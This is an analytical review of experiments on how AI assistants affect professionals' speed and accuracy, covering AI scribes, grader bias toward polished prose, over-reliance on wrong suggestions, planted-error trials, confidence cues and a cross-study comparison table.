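
### AI scribes in ordinary practice

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports a randomised trial of two such products, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX. In the trial, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used one of the products or worked as usual for two months from November 2024, covering 72,000 patient visits.

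| Group | Time per note before | Time per note during the trial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 4:30 | 3:49 | 41 seconds |
| Usual practice | 4:22 | 4:04 | 18 seconds |

Physicians using the Nabla scribe spent 15% less time per note than before, but those without a scribe also spent 7% less. Without a control group, Nabla would have appeared to cause the whole 15% reduction. The researchers estimate its effect at 9.5%. The two groups' reductions differed by 23 seconds per note, or just under 8 minutes a day for a physician who sees 20 patients.

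The reduction with DAX was smaller and did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. DAX may still save time, and this result does not prove that Nabla is better. Supporting that claim would require a direct comparison that found a significant difference between the two products.

Physicians using either product scored about 7% better than the control group on a measure of burnout, though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. Less burnout could matter more than the time saved to a hospital that is losing doctors.

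Physicians reported that the scribes' notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors. The most common errors were missing information and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild patient safety event. These reports show that physicians need to check the notes, but they do not give an error rate. Physicians can report only the mistakes they notice, and missing information is easy to overlook when the rest of a note reads well. To measure accuracy, researchers could compare a random sample of final notes from each group with recordings of the visits.

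The saving was much smaller than the 54% in the discharge-note study. One likely reason is that the Korean physicians were doing set writing tasks with an LLM draft each time, whereas the UCLA physicians were treating patients and could bypass the tool. Up to a tenth of patients also refused to be recorded. The UCLA figure is the better guide to what a clinic would save in its first two months.

### What graders of prose can miss

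An LLM writes clear, well-organised text whether or not its statements are true. Graders who score several qualities can therefore give a higher total to a less accurate document. Suppose they rate accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 5. If AI raises the last three scores by one point each and lowers accuracy by two, the total still rises by one.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, likewise points out that a polished sentence in a patent can be technically wrong, or can claim more or less than the inventor intended. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately from the total score, as Schwarcz and colleagues did. They found that students' work had become clearer on most tasks without clearly becoming more accurate.

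Even a separate accuracy score depends on what the graders check. If one of a memo's 20 statements about cases is false, a grader who looks up five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Experts recognise some errors without looking anything up, but invented cases with plausible names and real cases described slightly wrongly are hard to recognise. A count of hallucinations includes the invented cases but may leave out the misdescribed ones.

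The Signal reports a trial at Bocconi University in Milan in which 1,053 first-year students worked on a business case and three trained raters scored each answer against a rubric. Access to ChatGPT raised the average score from 2.09 to 2.95 on a 5-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores.

The Signal concludes that the rubric rewarded polished, standard answers instead of good thinking. That may be right, but more varied ideas are not necessarily better, and ChatGPT's answers may have deserved their higher scores. Measuring an outcome that does not depend on the writing, such as whether a recommendation would have worked, would help settle the question.

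Experts' preferences raise the same problem. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that, according to current and former lawyers at Google and Meta, experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents better than human-drafted ones. Attorneys can judge a patent's wording, but some faults may not appear until a competitor challenges the patent years later.

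Researchers can ask graders about harm as well as preference. *eventually the steam drill always wins* reproduces the abstract of a study in which law professors compared answers from LLMs and from other instructors, and could mark any answer as harmful, meaning likely to mislead students or hinder their learning. The professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the instructors' about 76% of the time. They marked 3.4% of Gemini's answers as harmful, while the share for individual instructors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

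In that study, the professors did not judge the preferred text to be especially harmful. This is evidence against the idea that good writing from an LLM usually hides bad content. But the professors could mark only the problems they noticed. The LLMs also worked alone, so the study did not test how well people correct a model's draft.

A more reliable method is to check the statements themselves, as the Duke researchers did with 187 of Scout's claims. For a trial of drafting, researchers can:

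1. Take a random sample of documents from the assisted and unassisted groups.
2. List every factual statement and citation in each document.
3. Have an expert who does not know the group check each one against its source.
4. Have another expert list the points that each document should have included, to catch omissions.
5. Report the number of serious errors per document and the share of documents with at least one.

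This takes much longer than grading, so researchers may have time to do it for only some of the documents. With 50 documents per group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 34% in the share with a serious error, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 20%. To detect the smaller rise equally reliably, they would need about 200 documents per group.

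## When experts follow wrong suggestions

AI assistance saves time partly by replacing work that would have exposed the AI's mistakes. A reviewer searching for a payment date reads several pages and may notice that two of them conflict. When the AI supplies a date and a supporting quote, the reviewer can just check one against the other. If the quote comes from the wrong part of the file, it still matches the date, and the reviewer moves on without noticing the mistake.

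Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, measured both the time people saved by using an LLM and the accuracy they lost by following its wrong answers. They asked 90 people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length, using either a search engine or an LLM. Each person made five comparisons. The researchers chose the fifth because the LLM often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

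| | Search engine | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four routine comparisons | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the comparison the LLM often got wrong | 93% | 47% |

All 27 people who chose the wrong car with the LLM had received a wrong figure from it. Nobody who saw that figure ran another query, although it was oddly small for a large car. People using the LLM and people using the search engine rated their results equally reliable. The wrong answer had the same form as the earlier correct ones, so nothing prompted people to check it.

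These participants were online workers using a tool built on GPT-3.5, and they could check the figure just by looking up one car's cargo space. Professionals often get answers that take much longer to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

### Over-reliance, anchoring and justified agreement

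When people agree with an AI more often after seeing its answers, the AI may have misled or corrected them. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI answer on a question the person would have got right alone. Justified agreement means accepting an AI answer that is right. Anchoring is the suggestion's influence on the person's judgement, and it can lead to either.

One way to tell them apart is to have people answer alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Only cases where the two answers differ are useful, because someone who already agreed with the AI had no decision to make.

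| First answer | AI's answer | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Justified agreement | Under-reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of right first answers that people give up when the AI is wrong. The rate of justified agreement is the share of wrong first answers that they replace when the AI is right. Studies should report both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. A switch fraction of 50% could mean that people switched to all of the AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones, or that they switched at random.

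For numerical judgements, researchers can measure anchoring with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose a lawyer values a claim at $100,000, sees an AI's estimate of $160,000 and settles on $130,000. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the lawyer moved halfway. The suggestion made the lawyer's estimate more accurate if the claim is really worth $150,000, but less accurate if it is worth $90,000. The weight of advice is the same in both cases, so researchers can measure anchoring without a reference answer, but they need one to measure over-reliance.

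Definitions of over-reliance vary. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the usual one as accepting an AI's output when it is incorrect, which includes questions the person would have got wrong anyway. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, the "over-reliance" rate was 66% for experienced tutors and 75.5% for online workers when they saw only the AI's label. These rates are the shares of people who were wrong when the AI was wrong. People who saw no AI suggestions made some of the same errors, so only the excess over their error rate can be attributed to the AI.

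Asking people to answer alone first may also change how they behave, because they have already thought about the question and may want to defend their answer. A trial with separate assisted and unassisted groups avoids this. Suppose that, on questions the AI gets wrong, 60% of unassisted people answer correctly but only 40% of assisted people do. The AI then misled at least a third of those who would have been right without it. Researchers can calculate this effect without knowing which individuals the AI misled.

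### When the gains outweigh the losses

If an AI is right on a share *p* of questions, its effect on people's accuracy is

change in accuracy = *p* × gain when the AI is right − (1 − *p*) × loss when it is wrong.

Suppose that people's accuracy rises by 7 points on the questions the AI gets right and falls by 25 points on those it gets wrong:

| AI's accuracy | Contribution of right answers | Contribution of wrong answers | Overall change |
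|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | +6.2 points | −3.0 points | +3.2 points |
| 78% | +5.5 points | −5.5 points | 0 |
| 70% | +4.9 points | −7.5 points | −2.6 points |

The AI breaks even when its accuracy equals loss / (gain + loss), which is 25 / 32, or about 78%. The same people, checking in the same way, would be more accurate with the tool on documents where it exceeds that threshold and less accurate on harder documents where it falls below.

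AI suggestions can lower skilled people's accuracy more than they can raise it. If people are already right 90% of the time, correct suggestions can add at most 10 percentage points, but wrong ones could take away up to 90. The possible loss is smaller in practice, because AI tends to make errors on questions that people also find hard.

The gain and the loss also depend on how much people trust the tool. If a new version is right 95% of the time instead of 88%, and people check as before, the benefit grows from 3.2 points to 5.4. If they check less, the loss on each wrong answer rises. The new version would help less than the old one only if that loss rose above about 70 points. That would be a large increase, but it could happen if people stopped checking altogether.

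### Trials with planted errors

An AI that is usually right makes few errors to study, so in some trials researchers add them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

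Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval from 8 to 20). If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did could have been about 40 points on the flawed cases.

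The comparison group had correct advice, so these figures combine the harm from wrong advice with the missed benefit of correct advice. They are therefore not the loss in the formula above. If correct advice would have raised scores on those cases by 10 points compared with no AI, wrong advice lowered them by 18. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the drop, but the experts still followed many wrong suggestions on mammograms they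 could probably have rated correctly alone. The task used images instead of documents, and most clinics would soon stop using a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases.

Planted errors let a trial separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the question. An LLM's own mistakes tend to be on difficult questions, so comparing them with its right answers mixes the two. In experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used hidden instructions to randomise whether an AI gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. A trial that randomises correctness and includes a group without AI can measure the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones on the same questions.

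The planted errors must resemble those the tool makes, though. Absurd errors are easy to catch and make people look more careful than they are. Errors an expert designed to deceive may be harder to catch than any the tool would make.

### Physicians who saw cited answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested 46 physicians on 16 dermatology questions each, before and after they saw an LLM's answers with citations. The LLM's errors occurred naturally rather than being planted by the researchers. After seeing its answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

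| | LLM right (644 decisions) | LLM wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians right at first | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
| Physicians right at the end | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Change | +16.1 points | −18.5 points |

*Calculated from the published counts.*

The LLM was right 87.5% of the time, so the overall gain is 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5, or 11.8 points. With the same gains and losses, the overall change would have been zero if the LLM had been right about 53% of the time. The questions the LLM got wrong were also harder for the physicians, who got only 52% of them right at first, which limited how far their accuracy could fall.

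Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them through over-reliance on the LLM. In the other six cases, the counts imply that the LLM had agreed with the physician's right answer and the physician changed it anyway. Bad advice does not explain these changes, which may have been second thoughts or slips.

Physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting the LLM's correct suggestions than by following its wrong ones. They kept 61 wrong answers when the LLM was right. If they had followed all of its correct suggestions and none of its wrong ones, they would have reached 94% accuracy, compared with their actual 82.6% and the LLM's 87.5%. But a count of answers doesn't show which mistakes would have harmed patients more.

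Whether the physicians thought that the sources supported the LLM's answer strongly predicted what they did:

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The researchers conclude that a source can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but the physicians rated the sources after seeing the LLM's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The figures on wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. To find out whether the sources themselves mislead people, researchers would need to randomly vary the sources shown with the same wrong answer.

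### Better answers that take longer

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, the published version of Goh and colleagues' management-reasoning trial, estimates that GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added 119 seconds per case (17 to 221).

The slowdown could have caused some of the improvement. Across both groups, physicians scored 0.6 points higher for each extra minute they spent, so a two-minute slowdown would account for about 1.2 of the 6.5 points. Adjusting for time reduced the gain to 5.4 points, and adjusting for the length of the answers reduced it further, to 3.7 points (from 0.7 to 6.7). These adjustments are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 affected how long physicians worked and how much they wrote. The researchers suggest testing a group that pauses to reconsider each case without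 AI.

Over-reliance would be hard to see in these scores, because the graders did not deduct points for wrong statements. Separate ratings of harm showed no clear difference. Graders rated 4.2% of responses with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it as highly likely to cause harm, and gave a medium likelihood to 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.0% against 43.7%), but that doesn't prove that they copied it, because two sets of answers can earn similar scores by making different points.

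### Policy experts and suggested labels

Measuring the influence of suggestions is harder when experts have no agreed answer key. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to label the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. The experts could assign each paragraph several topics from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another starting from GPT-4's labels, which they could correct. Every interview had one expert working with suggestions and another without them.

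| | Words per minute alone | Words per minute with GPT-4 | Agreement with GPT-4 alone (kappa) | Agreement with GPT-4's labels visible (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 110 | 130 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expert 2 | 92 | 215 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Expert 3 | 87 | 330 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Expert 4 | 251 | 208 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Published average | 96 | 225 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The average speed rose by 133%, a time saving of 57%. But the published average excludes Expert 4, who had been disturbed by interruptions and was slower with suggestions. Including Expert 4 reduces the increase to 64%, a time saving of 39%, and much of that increase comes from Expert 3.

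The experts' labels also matched GPT-4's more often when they had assistance. Unassisted experts chose 44% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, and assisted experts chose 71%. The researchers report these figures as GPT-4's precision, but GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the increase is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the experts.

For every 100 labels GPT-4 proposed, assisted experts accepted 27 more than unassisted experts chose. This difference is not evidence that the suggestions made the experts' work worse. Some of the extra labels may be wrong but plausible, while others may be topics that an expert working through 44 paragraphs with 20 possible labels had overlooked. If most were oversights, the assisted labels are more accurate. Using the unassisted labels as the answer key can't settle this, because each correction of an oversight would count as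 an error.

To find out, researchers could ask other experts who had not seen GPT-4's output to judge the disputed labels without knowing where each label came from. They could also replace a few of GPT-4's labels with wrong ones and count how many the experts accept.

Choi, Akter and colleagues link the higher speed to the stronger agreement with GPT-4, but the four experts' results don't clearly show this link. Expert 3 sped up the most, but their agreement with GPT-4 barely rose. Expert 4's agreement rose the most, but they slowed down. Each expert had only one interview in each condition, so differences between the interviews could explain either result.

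An earlier stage of the study suggests that people editing an AI's list may also overlook what it leaves out. Two experts who drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them finished with 12, while two who worked without it finished with 27. The assisted experts mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. The final list of 20 that all four experts agreed on included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. However, the two pairs read different interviews, and more topics are not necessarily better.

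### Agreement among people who see the same suggestions

Suggestions can also make independent annotators appear to confirm one another. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination during the pandemic, choosing from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's labels as text, and some saw those labels already selected.

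Without suggestions, all five people chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed. When those labels were already selected, all five chose 38%. At least three of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared.

Agreement rose here because everyone had seen the same suggestion. The people who accepted it were not giving independent opinions, so their high agreement is weaker evidence than usual that the question was clear and the answers were reliable.

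The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Without assistance, experts labeled 4 excerpts as mentioning people who based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when they had text suggestions. GPT-4 also looked more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

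As in the policy study, these results don't prove that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and the workers were not experts. The suggestions also didn't save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 seconds with labels already selected, although some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. With suggestions, workers felt more confident that they had understood the task, but their results on simple comprehension checks did not change.

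AI suggestions do not always influence experts this much. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinical practice. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from other physicians' notes, and it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. A classifier can miss subtle changes, but if physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale, it should have done much better than chance.

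### Judging a remedy

A remedy that makes people more sceptical of wrong answers can also make them more sceptical of right ones. In the earlier example, the AI adds 7 points when it is right and removes 25 when it is wrong. A warning might halve the loss to 12.5 points but cut the gain to 4. If the AI is right 70% of the time, this warning would reduce the overall harm from 2.6 points to about 1. At 88%, it would reduce the overall benefit from 3.2 points to 2. In this example, the warning is worth having only if the AI's accuracy is below about 81%.

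Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found this trade-off in an experiment with 400 online participants. The participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw GPT-4o's advice and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have been 62% if participants had chosen the right answer whenever they or GPT-4o had it.

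Bo and colleagues tested a reminder to verify the advice, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that gave reasoning but no final answer. On the logic questions, all three made people better at resisting wrong advice. Only the reminder clearly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad, and it did not do so on the bean estimates. People also took much longer when the advice left out the answer. A reminder takes almost no effort to add, but they warn that people may learn to ignore one they see every day.

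### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Recording an answer first gives people something to compare with the AI's, but it does not prevent over-reliance. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still gave up 35% of their correct answers when the LLM was wrong.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters when physicians consult AI, in a study of 70 US physicians. One group could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each diagnostic case. The other group answered first, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers and received a comparison of their analysis with GPT-4's.

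| | Without AI | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| Time per case | Not reported | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

*The score without AI comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second.*

The differences between the two AI groups in score (3 points) and time (57 seconds) were not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's treatment, physicians who used the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval from 1 to 16). The trial therefore does not support the idea that answering first improves the final result.

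Recording physicians' answers before they see the AI's analysis makes errors caused by the AI visible. Physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they saw the analysis. The group that used the AI from the start had no earlier answers to compare, so we can't tell how often the AI misled a physician in that group.

Having physicians answer first also created an unexpected problem. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it seems to have used them anyway, so its second opinion was not fully independent. In a sample of 29 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases without the physician's answers, the figure was 3%. Software could avoid this by generating and saving the AI's analysis before giving it the physician's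 answers.

Whether it is better to show AI advice before or after a person's first answer may depend on how much time they have. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, showing the advice later took longer under time pressure, and over-reliance on the later advice rose slightly. The researchers caution that this may depend on how they divided the time between the first answer and the revision. Someone who spends most of the time on a first answer has little left to check the AI's.

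### Showing the AI's confidence

A second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues produced the most encouraging result for confidence cues. All 120 participants compared cars using the same LLM, but some saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. Another group also saw the more confident measurements in green.

On the comparison where the LLM's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. The colours helped by prompting people to check. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours followed up on that comparison, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the previous comparison, where the LLM was right, only 5 of 24 with colours followed up, so people spent most of their extra time where it was useful.

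The design favoured the cues in two ways. The researchers set up the task so that the wrong numbers usually had low confidence. They also gave the LLM the correct measurements for every query except the first in the difficult comparison, so anyone who asked again could get the right figure. In ordinary use, an LLM may give a wrong number with high confidence, and a green mark on that number could even discourage checking. The LLM may also repeat the wrong number when asked again.

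These conditions may explain why highlighting helped people less in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. A cargo measurement marked in red is a specific fact that the reader can check with another query, whereas a highlighted word in a logical argument means that the model could have chosen a different word, which may have nothing to do with whether the conclusion is right. For document work, a useful cue would identify the doubtful claim and link to the page that could settle it. Before relying on such a cue, an office should check how many of the tool's errors it marks.

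### Explanations, training and prompts to think

Explaining the AI's reasoning may not stop experts from following wrong suggestions, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

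Another approach is to make people stop and think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts designed to do this for people checking an AI's writing plans and drafts. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those given a "what if" prompt missed them most often. This was the only significant difference between the prompts, and it was small. It seems the wording of a prompt can matter, so an office should test its own prompts on files with known errors and record how much time they add.

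## How the findings compare across kinds of task

Trials of different tasks usually also differ in their participants, tools and scoring, so a difference in their results may have nothing to do with the task. The fairest comparisons come from experiments that gave several kinds of task to the same people, or to randomly chosen halves of one group.

### Three tasks at one company

Klier and colleagues (2026) tested 128 employees of an industrial firm on acquiring, packaging and creating knowledge, some with a generative AI tool and some without. *GenAI in knowledge work*, Klier's University of Ulm page on what appears to be the same experiment, lists researching information, summarising content and developing new ideas as typical tasks.

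| Kind of task | Time with AI | Average quality with AI | Spread of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring knowledge | Faster | Lower | Wider |
| Packaging knowledge | Faster | Higher | Not wider |
| Creating knowledge | Faster | Higher | Not wider |

The lower average and wider spread for acquisition suggest that AI harmed some employees' research much more than others'.

The finding that the spread in quality widened only for acquisition is less certain. If each group had 64 people, the standard deviation of quality would have to change by about 40% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the spread may also have changed on the other two tasks without the researchers noticing.

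### Consultants and a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) is the final published report of a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to 18 short tasks about launching a new shoe and the other 373 to a business case. In each group, some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

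| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Business case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe launch, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked "25.1% more quickly", meaning they took 25.1% less time. On the business case, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the unassisted group, a relative fall of 23%. The abstract describes this as "19% less likely".

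In the business case, consultants had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in the interview notes showed that it was wrong. The researchers adjusted the case in pretests until GPT-4 could not solve it without extensive guidance. The 19-point loss therefore shows how much harm a tool can do when it fails on a task that looks like the ones it does well, not how often AI misleads consultants.

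Graders who did not know the correct recommendation rated the AI group's answers more coherent, including the wrong ones. The introduction to prompting slightly improved work on the shoe launch, but it evidently did not teach consultants when to distrust the model, since those who received it were another 10 points less accurate on the business case (p = 0.08).

### The trials side by side

The table below covers finding and analysing information first, then drafting and developing ideas, and finally judgement. It leaves out comparisons of only one or two people and trials in which researchers planted errors in the AI's answers.

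| Trial | Task | Participants | Model or tool (year) | Change in time | Change in accuracy or quality | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | Checking court files | 66 law students | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 26% saved | +5.3 points | Fixed key |
| Gao and colleagues | Searching patients' records | 20 clinical staff | Scout (2026*) | 38% saved | No clear change in accuracy | Grade |
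| Gartlehner and colleagues | Extracting data from studies | Teams on six reviews | Claude (2025*) | 41 minutes saved per study | +2.0 points | Blinded check |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Questions about a report | Central bank staff | GPT-4o (2024) | 34% saved | +17% | Grade |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Analysing data | Central bank staff | GPT-4o (2024) | No clear change | −12% | Fixed key |
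| Broccia and colleagues | Finding faults in specifications | 34 students | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (2024–25) | No clear change | Lower | Fixed key |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Comparing cars | 90 online workers | GPT-3.5 (2022) | 53% saved | +3 points on routine questions, −46 on a hard one | Fixed key |
| Klier and colleagues | Acquiring knowledge | 128 employees | AI tool (2026*) | Faster | Lower | Quality rating |
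| Klier and colleagues | Packaging knowledge | Same 128 employees | AI tool (2026*) | Faster | Higher | Quality rating |
| Noy and Zhang | Short professional texts | 453 professionals | ChatGPT (2022) | 40% saved | +18% | Grade |
| Choi and colleagues | Four legal texts | 59 law students | GPT-4 (2023) | 12% to 32% saved | −0.07 to +0.24 out of 4 | Grade |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Six legal tasks | 127 law students | o1-preview, Vincent AI (2024) | 12% to 37% saved on five | +8% to +28% on four | Grade |
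| Autor and colleagues | Drafting part of a patent | 133 patent lawyers | InFlow (2025*) | Not reported | +0.34 to +0.38 standard deviations | Grade |
| JUCM | Discharge notes | 6 physicians | LLM drafts | 54% saved | +0.18 out of 5 for correctness | Grade |
| UCLA Health | Notes in ordinary practice | 238 physicians | Nabla, DAX (2024*) | 9.5% saved with Nabla | Not measured | None |
| Magesh and colleagues | Questions for benefit claims | 8 adjudicators | LLaMA-3 8B (2024) | No clear change | No clear change | Preference |
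| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Launching a shoe | 385 consultants | GPT-4 (2023) | 25% saved | +32% | Grade |
| Klier and colleagues | Creating knowledge | Same 128 employees | AI tool (2026*) | Faster | Higher | Quality rating |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Choosing a brand | 373 consultants | GPT-4 (2023) | 18% to 30% saved | −19 points | Fixed key |
| Goh and colleagues | Planning patient care | 92 physicians | GPT-4 (2023) | 119 seconds longer | +6.5 points | Grade |
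| Everett and colleagues | Diagnosing patients | 70 physicians | Customised GPT-4 (2025*) | Not reported | +7 to +10 points | Grade |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy* | Dermatology questions | 46 physicians | LLM with citations (2026*) | Not reported | +11.8 points | Fixed key |
| Choi, Akter and colleagues | Labelling interviews | 4 policy experts | GPT-4 (2023) | 39% saved | Unknown | Agreement only |

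*Years show when the model came out or, with an asterisk, when the trial took place or appeared. The figures for Noy and Zhang are those that Fitzpatrick and colleagues give.*

AI saved time in 16 of the 20 rows that report time. Accuracy or quality fell in four rows: data analysis, fault-finding, acquiring knowledge and choosing a brand. Three of those four scored answers against a fixed key. The fourth, Klier's knowledge-acquisition task, is the only row with grades or quality ratings that shows an overall fall.

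Part of this pattern may come from the choice of tasks, since researchers use fixed answer keys for tasks where an answer can be plainly wrong. But the scoring method can also change the result for the same piece of work. The consultants' answers, for example, were less accurate but more coherent.

### Ease of checking

Most of the results in the table fit the explanation that AI helps when checking its answer takes a person less work than producing one. The court tool made checking easier by putting a quote beside each answer. In the business case, a consultant could check GPT-4's recommendation only by rereading the interviews and comparing them with the spreadsheet, which was most of the work of producing a recommendation.

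Klier's results are consistent with this too. An employee can compare a summary with its source and judge an idea by reading it, but may have to redo a piece of research to check that it is right and complete.

The central bank's data task fits the pattern less well. Scores were lower with AI, even though checking a number should have been fairly easy. However, the unassisted group already scored close to full marks, so AI could raise scores very little, and any unnoticed error could only lower them.

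Most of these comparisons also came from trials that were not designed to test ease of checking. Spatharioti and colleagues came closer to testing it when they coloured the LLM's doubtful figures, and people checked and corrected more of them. A direct test would give people the same AI answers, including errors, and vary only how long it takes to reach the evidence.

### Why research got worse while fact-finding got better

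Accuracy held steady or rose in the trials on court files, patients' records and research papers, which gave people a fixed set of documents and told them what to look for. Someone researching a topic has to decide which sources matter and when to stop, and a fluent answer may lead them to stop too early. This difference may explain why Klier's acquisition result seems to conflict with those trials.

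Fitzpatrick and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single report. Staff with AI did worse when an answer was spread across the document than when it was in one section.

The tools may also have differed. The court's tool and Scout pointed people to the evidence in the file, whereas a general chatbot may cite a poor source or none. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the same questions with a fixed set of documents and with open search, and test each version with and without linked quotes.

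The wider spread may reflect differences in how well people question a chatbot and check its answers. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), 179 students spent three days learning how LLMs work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except LLMs. The ChatGPT group did better on average, but its results varied widely. Students' skill at prompting an LLM and verifying its output predicted who gained, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving beginners a map of the topic reduced the differences.

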